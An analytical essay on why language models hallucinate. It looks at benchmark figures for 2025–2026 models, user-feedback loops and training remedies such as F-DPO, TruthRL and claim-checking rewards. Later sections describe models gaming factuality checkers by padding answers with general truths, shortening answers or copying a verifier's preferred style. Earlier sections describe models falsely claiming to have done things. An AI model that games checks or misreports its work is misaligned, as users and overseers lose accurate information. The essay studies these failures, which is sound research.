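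The tests on flagged conversations can make a new model look better than it is. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong, and their errors are unrelated. If testers collect 1,000 questions that the older model got wrong, the newer one will get only about 100 of them wrong, even though it is no more reliable overall. Real models share many errors, which makes the effect smaller. It would be smaller still if the flags came from models older than both models being compared, but the card says only that they came from users of "prior models".

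Flagged conversations also contain only errors that somebody noticed. A user who believed an invented birthplace had no reason to report it, so it never entered the test. A company could therefore improve steadily on this measure while unnoticed errors stayed as common as before. OpenAI warns against reading these figures as the error rate in ordinary use, because the conversations come from cases especially prone to hallucination.

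Some headline hallucination figures may measure false claims a model makes about itself. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a drop from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark". The page puts this benchmark under alignment and describes a similar, threefold drop in false claims about the model's own abilities, so the benchmark probably measures statements such as "I have saved the file" rather than invented birthplaces.

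That figure also changed from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2% in about a day, according to archived copies of the launch page that Forlini (2026) examined in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*. OpenAI attributed the changes across the page to fixes and ordinary noise in evaluations. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card did not give the number of questions in the test. Without that number, no one outside the company can calculate a margin of error.

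Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview reports abstentions separately from wrong answers. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to the card, the model gave wrong answers to 12.1% of questions on a multilingual factual test and answered "Unsure" to 55.2%. If the rest were correct, it abstained on about four in five of the questions it did not get right. On a separate test whose questions contained false premises, it rejected the premise 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had made that test harder, so these two figures are not comparable with those in its earlier cards.

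### Counting wrong answers against abstentions

A benchmark called AA-Omniscience measures something closer to the incentive to fabricate. Its operator, the testing firm Artificial Analysis, asks factual questions without giving models a search tool, and counts wrong answers and abstentions separately. Leaving partly correct answers aside, its hallucination rate is

$$H = \frac{W}{W + A}$$

where $W$ is the number of wrong answers and $A$ the number of abstentions. Correct answers do not enter the formula. A rate of 59% means that when the model did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time and admitted that it did not know the other 41%.

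The June 2026 figures come from a blog post, arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), and the November figures come from 极客公园. The June figures may be from a different version of the test than the November ones, which use version 1.1.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Reported in |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86% | June 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 48% | June 2026 |
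| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36% | June 2026 |
| GLM-5.2 | 28% | June 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | November 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% | November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% | November 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | November 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 8% | November 2026 |

The safest comparison between versions is the rise from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Like the system card's results on failed searches and hidden obstacles, this rise suggests that the newer model is less likely to acknowledge that it lacks something. 极客公园 adds that the newer model's score on a mental-health test fell because it tended to answer when it should have asked for more context. The article blames a rushed release, but OpenAI has not published enough about the training to test this or any other explanation, including a change in what raters rewarded.

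A model with a higher hallucination rate does not necessarily give more wrong answers, because the share of all questions it gets wrong is $H(1-a)$, where $a$ is its accuracy. If GPT-6 Astra had been right on 50% of the questions, it would have been wrong on 25% of them. GPT-6.2 Astra would also be wrong on 25% if its accuracy were about 58%, despite its higher $H$. These accuracies are hypothetical, but Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) does rank the newer model second only to Claude Fable 5.2 for accuracy on this test. A user with ordinary questions might therefore notice no difference, while someone who asks about obscure scientists would receive more invented answers.

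Two reports give different hallucination rates for Google's model on the same version of the same test. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, gives 4.2%, while 极客公园 gives 11%. Confusion between the two measures may explain the difference. Both figures would be correct if 4.2% were the share of all questions and the model had answered about 62% of them correctly. That is only a guess, and Voss describes the model as unreleased, so the two reports may concern different builds.

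The rates differ much more between companies than between versions. Some form of preference training is standard across the industry, yet the rates range from 8% to 94%. Raters' preferences evidently do not force a company to release a model that guesses at everything. Google may have used better-informed raters, penalised wrong answers directly, or done something unrelated to preferences. The scores are consistent with any of these explanations.

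Because models take the test without a search tool, it is a good measure of what they do when they lack a fact, but it doesn't reliably predict how often users see fabrications, since most chatbots can now look things up. The test may also treat a hedged wrong answer ("I think it was Leeds, but I'm not sure") the same as an unhedged one, although the difference matters to readers.

### What companies can learn from users

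Judging by OpenAI's documents, companies use live feedback in at least three ways. They can include it in the reward, use it to choose between candidate models, and build a test set from errors that users flag. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This could help with advice that turns out badly, but not with errors that users never discover, such as an invented birthplace.

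Users' feedback can also reach a new model indirectly. OpenAI writes that its example answers for supervised fine-tuning come from people or from existing models. If an older model learned to invent facts because users rated such answers highly, a newer model could learn to do the same by imitating it, even if OpenAI had stopped using the ratings. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it filters false claims out of those examples.

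Few public accounts describe chatbots that train continuously on users' actions, but academic researchers have tried something similar with recorded conversations. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that only 1–3% of users ever press a feedback button, and that those who do tend to hold extreme opinions. Many more show what they think in their next message, by complaining, correcting the model or rephrasing the request. GPT-4 found signs of dissatisfaction in 12% of 88,920 ChatGPT conversations and signs of satisfaction in only 5%.

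Their method turns the complaints into training pairs for DPO. The reply a user disliked becomes the rejected answer. The current model then reads the whole conversation, including the complaint and an instruction to do better, and writes a new reply that becomes the preferred answer. After one pass of training, the improved model writes new replies and the process repeats.

The researchers ran two rounds of training on two Qwen2.5 chat models. With all the complaints, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on WildBench rose from 48.66 to 51.69, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, rose from 37.7% to 46.6%. The 14-billion-parameter model also ended above its starting point on both benchmarks, although its win rate fell from 48.6% to 45.3% between the first and second rounds. These results suggest that complaints are a useful signal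 of general quality.

The method builds each preference pair without checking that the new reply is true. A user who complains "that's the wrong town" might get another wrong town, which then counts as the preferred answer. If a user complains about "I don't know", an honest abstention becomes the rejected answer.

Abstentions are also easier to complain about, because every user can recognise one, while few can recognise a wrong answer about an obscure subject. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions about obscure scientists by inventing a town 60 times and abstaining 40 times. Perhaps a quarter of the users who receive an abstention object, compared with perhaps one in twenty of those who receive an invented town. The result is ten complaints about abstentions and three about inventions. Training on those 13 pairs would mostly discourage the model from admitting ignorance, even though every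 complaint about a town was justified. The benchmarks used to test DRIFT measure overall quality, so they might not reveal this change.

### Whether users notice

The harm in that example comes from users who do not notice fabrications. There is little direct evidence on how often users notice them, and much of it comes from people who have already noticed a problem.

Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected about 3,600 posts and 140,000 comments written in the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Users described catching the chatbot's flattery and false agreement by comparing its answers with what they already knew or with books, search engines or other chatbots, and by rephrasing their questions to see whether it contradicted itself.

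These checks work less well for an obscure birthplace. People who ask for it usually don't know the answer, and other sources may not have it. Asking again may not help either, since the tuned model mostly repeated its confident errors when Huang and colleagues resampled it. The Reddit data also exclude anyone who never found out they were fooled.

In *GPT-5 Is Making Huge Factual Errors, Users Say*, Al-Sibai quotes a GPT-5 user who wondered how often they had accepted false information without checking it. Participants in Zhou and colleagues' study trusted plainly worded answers, which suggests that the worry is reasonable.

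Court filings provide stronger evidence, because a judge or opposing lawyer eventually looks up the citations. Voss reports that a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases with AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, compared with roughly 200 a year earlier. In one case, a court ordered lawyers to pay more than $110,000 after they submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations. Lawyers have training, access to legal databases and a strong reason to check citations, which takes only a minute or so each.

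The tracker's total could have risen without chatbots fabricating more, because more lawyers use them, courts have learned what to look for, and the count is cumulative. The tracker also leaves out invented citations that nobody caught and those that lawyers corrected in drafts. The cases do show that fabrications from released systems often get past a first reader who could have caught them.

Users' ratings may not track accuracy, since a user may give a thumbs-down for tone, length or a refusal. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, which is plausible, but it is still unclear what a thumbs-up means. None of the studies above compares users' ratings with a fact-check of the same answers. A company could do this fairly cheaply by taking a few thousand rated answers to factual questions from its own logs, having researchers verify them, and comparing the approval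 rates of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

### Reading the version history

Even in a clean comparison, a difference between two versions can have several causes. A new model has usually had different pretraining, which changes the facts it has learned, and different reinforcement learning with a different mix of rewards. The company may also have changed how long the model reasons before it answers. OpenAI reports its launch scores as the maximum at any level of reasoning effort, and cautions in its system cards that figures for older models may come from later updates.

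A chatbot can change between releases too. For *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) put the same questions to five chatbot configurations through their ordinary web interfaces for 30 days in September and October 2026. Three times, a chatbot's answers shifted along with a change in the service that was barely visible or invisible to users. On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2026 instead of January, and its judgments changed on exactly those days. The questions asked for opinions on policy, but the same problem would affect anyone tracking invented birthplaces through a chat window, since a tester who finds fewer in October than in September may have tested a different system.

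With those limits, there is strong evidence that released models still guess when they could abstain. On AA-Omniscience, every model in the table sometimes gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining, and several do so more often than not. The test does not show how much of this comes from preference training, since base models also guess.

The evidence for inheritance between versions is weaker. Some fabrication appears in every generation, but each new model starts from a base model that fabricates, so the tendency could arise afresh each time. The rates in OpenAI's cards went up with o3, up again with GPT-5.1, down with GPT-5.2 and GPT-6, and up with GPT-6.2 on the tests where the model lacks a file or a search tool. Those tests differ, but the declines are hard to reconcile with a tendency that simply passed from version to version and grew. Developers may have countered such a tendency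 with other changes, in which case the published rates show only the net result.

Three findings are needed to show that users' ratings reward hallucinations and that training then amplifies them. Only the first is public, which is that OpenAI has trained on users' ratings. No company has released data showing that users rate invented facts above abstentions, or published a comparison of two versions of a model that differ only in whether they were trained on those ratings. The GPT-4o episode makes such a loop more plausible, because it shows that users' approval can pull a model away from what its developers wanted. But OpenAI withdrew the flattering version within a week and has never published the ratings users gave it.

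## Training changes that test the cause

If models fabricate because raters choose answers without checking them, then correcting those choices and changing nothing else should reduce fabrication. Many published remedies reduce hallucination, but most add something new, such as an answer key or a search engine, which could help whatever the original cause was, so their success doesn't show that raters' choices were to blame. The informative experiments include a second training run that is identical except for the suspected flaw.

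### Correcting the choices

Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, come closest to such a test. They started from about 80,000 public comparisons, which people and AI models had judged, and had GPT-4o-mini label each answer as factual ($h = 0$) or hallucinated ($h = 1$). Their method, F-DPO, subtracts the preferred answer's label from the rejected one's:

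$$d = h_l - h_w$$

If $d$ is −1, a hallucinated answer has beaten a factual one, and the software swaps the two. F-DPO also adds a margin λ to the DPO loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\,(\Delta - \lambda\, d)\right)$$

As before, Δ is how much training has raised the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and 1/β is the penalty coefficient. In the paper, β is the coefficient itself, so the formula there multiplies by β. λ is 100 in the main experiments. When both answers have the same label, $d$ is zero and the loss is the ordinary DPO loss.

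Suppose a rater preferred the invented answer "She was born in Leeds" to "I don't know". The labels should be 1 and 0, so $d$ is −1 and the preferred and rejected answers are swapped. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1, ordinary DPO would start with a push of 0.05 towards the Leeds answer. After the swap, the same push favours "I don't know". The margin doubles the push to 0.10 and keeps it near that level until Δ approaches 100, whereas the ceiling that Huang and colleagues proposed would stop the push early.

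The table gives the share of answers to held-out prompts that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

| Model | Start | Ordinary DPO | Swap only | Margin only | Both (F-DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 28.0% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 17.6% | 15.0% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 15.4% |
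| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.4% | 8.8% | 6.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | – | – | 30.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | – | – | 11.6% |

Ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate in five of the seven models and lowered it in two. F-DPO produced a lower rate than ordinary DPO in all seven, although Gemma 2 2B still ended with a higher rate than it started with.

The "swap only" column is the best evidence about the cause, because the swap changes which answer counts as preferred without changing the loss. The hallucination rate fell in all five models tested. In the four where ordinary DPO had raised it, the swap either removed almost all of the increase or brought the rate below its level before DPO, as we would expect if the misordered pairs had caused the increase.

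The larger improvements come with the margin, but they are harder to interpret. The margin strengthens training on pairs where a factual answer beats a hallucinated one, so it acts as extra training in factuality. According to the formula, it also nearly removes the effect of any misordered pair that hasn't been swapped, since $d$ is −1 there and the loss starts close to zero. The drop for Qwen3-8B from 42.4% to 8.4% is therefore weaker evidence about raters than the smaller changes from swapping. Swapping alone took that model only from 30.2% to 28.0%.

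Even the swap calls for caution, because GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and judged the results, so a model could improve by learning patterns that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. GPT-4o-mini also gave a factuality score of 1 to an answer that agreed to help crack a government agency's encryption and 9 to a refusal, which suggests that its scores partly measure whether an answer is appropriate. However, its scores correlated at 0.8 with human annotations on a sample. On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, which need no judge, Qwen2.5-14B went from 50.0% to 47.2% after ordinary DPO and to 58.5% after F-DPO.

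The data also mixed raters' choices with synthetic pairs. Chaduvula's team had a language model rewrite correct answers to include two or three subtle errors, then balanced the mixture to 45,000 pairs. The paper gives counts by pair type only after swapping, so it's unclear how many of the raters' choices the rule reversed.

F-DPO may also work worst on the question about the obscure scientist. Under the labelling prompt, GPT-4o-mini has to count vague or incomplete answers as hallucinated, which could include "I don't know". Both answers would then get a 1, and F-DPO would keep the rater's preference for Leeds. GPT-4o-mini also gets only the question and the answer, with no documents to check, so it might accept Leeds as factual. In that case $d$ would be 1 with Leeds as the preferred answer, and the margin would double the push towards the invented answer.

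F-DPO doesn't seem to have reduced helpfulness much. GPT-4o-mini rated all seven F-DPO models more helpful than their starting versions on the held-out prompts. On the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, six of the seven hallucinated less than their ordinary DPO counterparts. The exception was again Qwen3-8B, whose hallucination rate rose from 1.7% in the starting version to 3.0%, while its helpfulness score fell from 8.21 to 8.00.

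### What an abstention is worth

Another suspected flaw is that the reward treats "I don't know" as a failure. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, varied exactly that. Their reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ a & \text{if the model abstains} \\ -1 & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

with $a = 0$ as the standard setting. A guess that is right with probability $q$ earns $2q - 1$ on average, so it beats abstaining when

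$$q > \frac{1+a}{2}$$

At $a = 0$ the model should answer only when it is more likely right than wrong, the same threshold as a penalty of 1 in Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule. A right-or-wrong reward sets $a$ to −1, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected reward than abstaining. In the birthplace example, where no town has more than a 5% chance of being right, guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining at −1 and a lower one at every other value in the table below.

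Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on questions from the CRAG benchmark, accompanied by web pages. Another language model graded the answers against an answer key.

| Value of abstaining ($a$) | Guess pays above | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
| −1 (right-or-wrong) | 0% | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
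| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

Wrong answers fall and abstentions rise with each increase in $a$. Because only the value of an abstention changed, this steady trend is harder to attribute to another cause than a single before-and-after difference would be. Accuracy also falls. Raising $a$ from −1 to 0 halves the wrong answers and lowers accuracy by 3.7 points, while raising it further to 0.5 lowers accuracy by another 6.1 points and reduces wrong answers by only 3.6 points.

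Without the web pages, the model has to rely on memory, as it would for an obscure birthplace. Averaged over four benchmarks, the right-or-wrong reward raised Llama's share of wrong answers from 53.1% to 63.3%, while the version with $a = 0$ lowered it to 20.5%. Qwen2.5-7B's share rose from 61.4% to 70.6% with the right-or-wrong reward and fell to 12.9% with $a = 0$. With $a = 0$, Qwen's accuracy also fell from 22.7% to 18.6%, so it sometimes declined to answer when it could have answered correctly.

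GRPO, the training algorithm, rewards answers relative to their group's average, so the 50% threshold can be seen within a single group. Suppose the model gives eight answers, of which one is right, three are wrong and four are abstentions. With $a = 0$, the average reward is −0.25, so the abstentions are above average and become more likely. If three were right and one wrong, the average would be +0.25 and training would discourage abstaining. Under the right-or-wrong reward, an abstention always scores the same as a wrong answer, and one correct guess in the group is enough to make both less likely.

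This is good evidence that the score for an abstention controls guessing, but here the score came from an answer key rather than from raters, who may score abstentions much lower. In the birthplace example with 10% checking, a right answer scores 0.97 above an abstention and a wrong one scores 0.55 above it. If we rescale the scores so that a right answer gets +1 and a wrong one gets −1, an abstention gets about −3.7, far below any abstention score in the table.

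The checker must also recognise correct answers. When Wei and colleagues replaced the model that marked answers with a simple rule-based checker, wrong answers fell to 3.6%, but the published scores imply that correct answers fell to zero, because the trained model abstained on nearly every question. If a checker recognises only a share $s$ of correct answers, a guess with probability $q$ of being correct has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when $q > 1/(2s)$. When $s$ is below one half, abstaining is always better, even if the model is certain of the answer.

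The same study also measured hallucination over several rounds of training, which is rare. It repeated DPO on Llama with preference pairs built from the answer key, in which "I don't know" was preferred to a wrong answer whenever the original model had failed a question 256 times. The average share of wrong answers was 51.1% after the initial DPO, fell to 48.7%, 45.7% and 31.7% over the next three rounds, and rose to 42.8% in the round after that. The researchers attribute the rise to repeated training on fixed batches of pairs. Whatever the cause, hallucination can rise between rounds even when the labels reward honesty.

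### Paying for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, let the model answer every time but make it state how confident it is. Their method, RLCR, adds a penalty from weather forecasting, the Brier score. If $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence between 0 and 1, the reward is

$$r = z - (c - z)^2$$

For an answer that is right with probability $q$, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence $c$ equals $q$, and that maximum is $q^2$. The model therefore does best by giving its most likely answer and stating the true chance that it is right. If the model names a town that has a 5% chance of being right, its average reward is 0.0025 if it states 5% confidence and −0.81 if it states 95%. A right-or-wrong reward averages 0.05 in both cases.

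With a logarithmic penalty, another standard way to score forecasts, a model can do better by being wrong on purpose. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would score about −0.19 at best, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would score 0. Damani and colleagues prove that bounded penalties such as the Brier score can avoid this.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each depend on two paragraphs, and removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. Accuracy was about the same under RLCR (62.1%) and the right-or-wrong reward (63.0%), but the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.03 under RLCR and 0.37 under the right-or-wrong reward. On six other datasets, right-or-wrong training widened the gap from 0.40 to 0.46, while RLCR narrowed it to 0.21. Prompting the right-or-wrong model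 to reason about its uncertainty only reduced its HotpotQA gap from 0.37 to 0.34.

The comparison supports the claim that the reward causes overconfidence, since both models trained on the same questions with the same algorithm. It isn't evidence about how often a model invents answers. Since $q^2$ is never negative, naming a town always earns at least as much as a wrong answer with zero confidence, so a model trained this way will still say "Leeds", followed by "5%". Whether that helps depends on whether the product displays the number. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach to the confidence a model expresses while reasoning. Both methods use an answer key, unlike Leng and colleagues' remedy, which treats a high reward score as a sign of correctness.

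### Rewards that check claims

Most questions people ask a chatbot have no prepared answer to grade against. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) used software to split each answer into single claims and check them against Wikipedia. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer whichever of two answers had the larger share of supported claims. For Llama 2, errors per short biography fell from 5.2 with supervised fine-tuning to 2.0 with this method, while correct facts rose from 12.2 to 17.1. Human evaluators, given the relevant Wikipedia article, found a similar improvement in Llama 1, from 58% of facts correct to 85%.

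That shows a factuality reward works, but it provides little evidence about why models hallucinated before, because the experiment didn't include a matched model trained on ordinary preferences. The nearest comparison is Meta's chat model, which had much more training of other kinds.

*FLAME* (2024) addressed the loss of helpfulness by applying factuality preferences only to instructions that call for facts. The win rate against a baseline rose from 46.8% to 51.7%, but errors per biography also rose, from 25.3 to 30.3.

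Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) test the cause better in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* because they trained the same models with different rewards. One reward was a language model's rating of overall quality from 0 to 10, made without looking anything up. In one of their examples, correcting a factual error raised this rating by only 0.1. Another reward was VeriScore, the share of claims that web pages support. Their own reward was 1 if the retrieved pages contradicted nothing in the answer and 0 otherwise.

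| Reward for Qwen3-8B | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 60.6% |
| Quality judge | 65.4% | 58.4% |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% |
| No contradiction found | 37.5% | 27.6% |

Training with the judge that didn't check raised the rate of false claims in long answers by 3.5 points, and by 1.9 points in the smaller Qwen3-4B. It slightly lowered the rate of wrong short answers in both models. The direction of these results supports the causal claim only for long answers, and the effect is small compared with that of checking. The judge was also a model, and people might reward different things.

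With the contradiction check, "I don't know" always earns 1 and a guess earns $q$ on average, so the reward alone would favour abstaining on every question. The KL penalty keeps the model from doing this. On PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying fame, the trained model abstained 55% of the time. Wrong answers fell from 71% to 27%, and correct answers fell from about 20% to 18%. In biographies, the number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 to 8.6).

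The obscure scientist, though, would probably never have entered the training set, because Chen, Asai and colleagues dropped every prompt for which they found fewer than three web pages. If such a question did get in and no page mentioned a birthplace, nothing would contradict the invented answer "Leeds", and it would earn the same full reward as "I don't know". Training would then favor neither answer and leave the model's starting habit unchanged. An answer that names the right town but cites a nonexistent obituary might also pass, because pages about the scientist are unlikely to contain anything that contradicts the citation.

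When no reference text exists, Tian and colleagues turn each claim into a question, sample 20 answers from a model, usually the base model, and use the share that agree as the truth score. A claim about a birthplace would score very low if the model's guesses were spread over forty towns. Training on these scores cut errors per Llama 2 biography from 5.2 to 2.1, nearly as much as checking claims against Wikipedia did, but correct facts fell from 12.2 to 11.3. On medical questions, errors in Llama 1's answers rose slightly. Using the base model is probably wise, since Huang and colleagues found that after tuning, disagreement between samples no longer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

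### How models exploit the checker

A policy can raise a factuality score without becoming more informative. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, asked an early version of their model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details about his work were not readily available, then gave a long series of facts about immigration law, and all of its claims were correct.

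Researchers rewarded Llama 3.1 8B for factual precision, $F/(T+1)$, where $F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ the total. Precision rose from 45.0% to 69.7%, but a GPT-4o judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's only 43.5% of the time. When they added a bonus for detail, precision rose to 74.5% and the win rate fell to 36.9%, because the model padded its answers with general truths. A bonus for answers that a language model judged better than the original model's fixed most of this problem, with 68.1% precision and a 54.4% win rate. The researchers did not have people check these results, citing cost.

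Their formula also treats abstention oddly. One more claim, true with probability $q$, raises the expected precision score when

$$q > \frac{F}{T+1}$$

After nine supported claims, the threshold is 90%, so the model should leave a doubtful birthplace out of a biography. But an empty answer has $F = 0$, so its threshold is zero. If the question asks only for the birthplace, "I don't know" and a wrong town both score zero for precision, so a wrong guess is not penalized, much as on an exam that marks answers only right or wrong.

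Chen, Asai and colleagues found other exploits. With a weak KL penalty (a coefficient of 0.001), the model gave very short answers, which contain few claims that could be contradicted. Tripling the penalty stopped this. When the verifier rated factuality from 0 to 10 instead of giving a yes or no, the model learned to write in the style that the verifier scored highly.

When training checks only the final answer, the reasoning can still contain false claims, and Atmakuru and Goyal found that models retain them. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) adds a reward for the reasoning itself, using a language model to check each sentence against the evidence. This method requires evidence for every step, so it too is limited to well-documented subjects.

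### Helping raters check

Developers could also keep human raters and make checking easier. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. Paid raters who could search the web judged 75.1% of the sentences correctly, spending about two and a half minutes on each. An AI system with a search engine judged 87.7% correctly. The best result, 91.3%, came from accepting the AI's verdict when its confidence was high and otherwise taking a majority vote of people who could see the evidence it had found.

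On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, showing raters only search results and quotations raised their individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped when the AI was right, but they followed the AI too often when it was wrong, and the overall gain disappeared. Showing two AI arguments for opposite verdicts didn't help either.

The birthplace example assumed that a checked fabrication wins 5% of comparisons. If it won 25%, roughly the error rate of the unaided raters, the break-even checking rate would rise from 31% to 44%. If it won 9%, the error rate of the best combination, the break-even rate would be about 33%. So better tools could help a good deal even if raters checked no more often. These figures are only rough guides, because judging one sentence isn't the same task as choosing between two answers.

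Jain and colleagues did not train a model on any of these judgments, so the effect on fabrication is still a prediction. Testing it would mean training two copies of one model on the same pairs of answers, one copy using judgments made with the evidence on screen and the other using judgments made without it.

The help may also wear off. In a later wave, raters from the same pool had more practice and were 82.7% accurate without help. The evidence display no longer improved their accuracy on the hard sentences, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate. A company that collects comparisons every week would have to keep testing whether its tools still help its raters.
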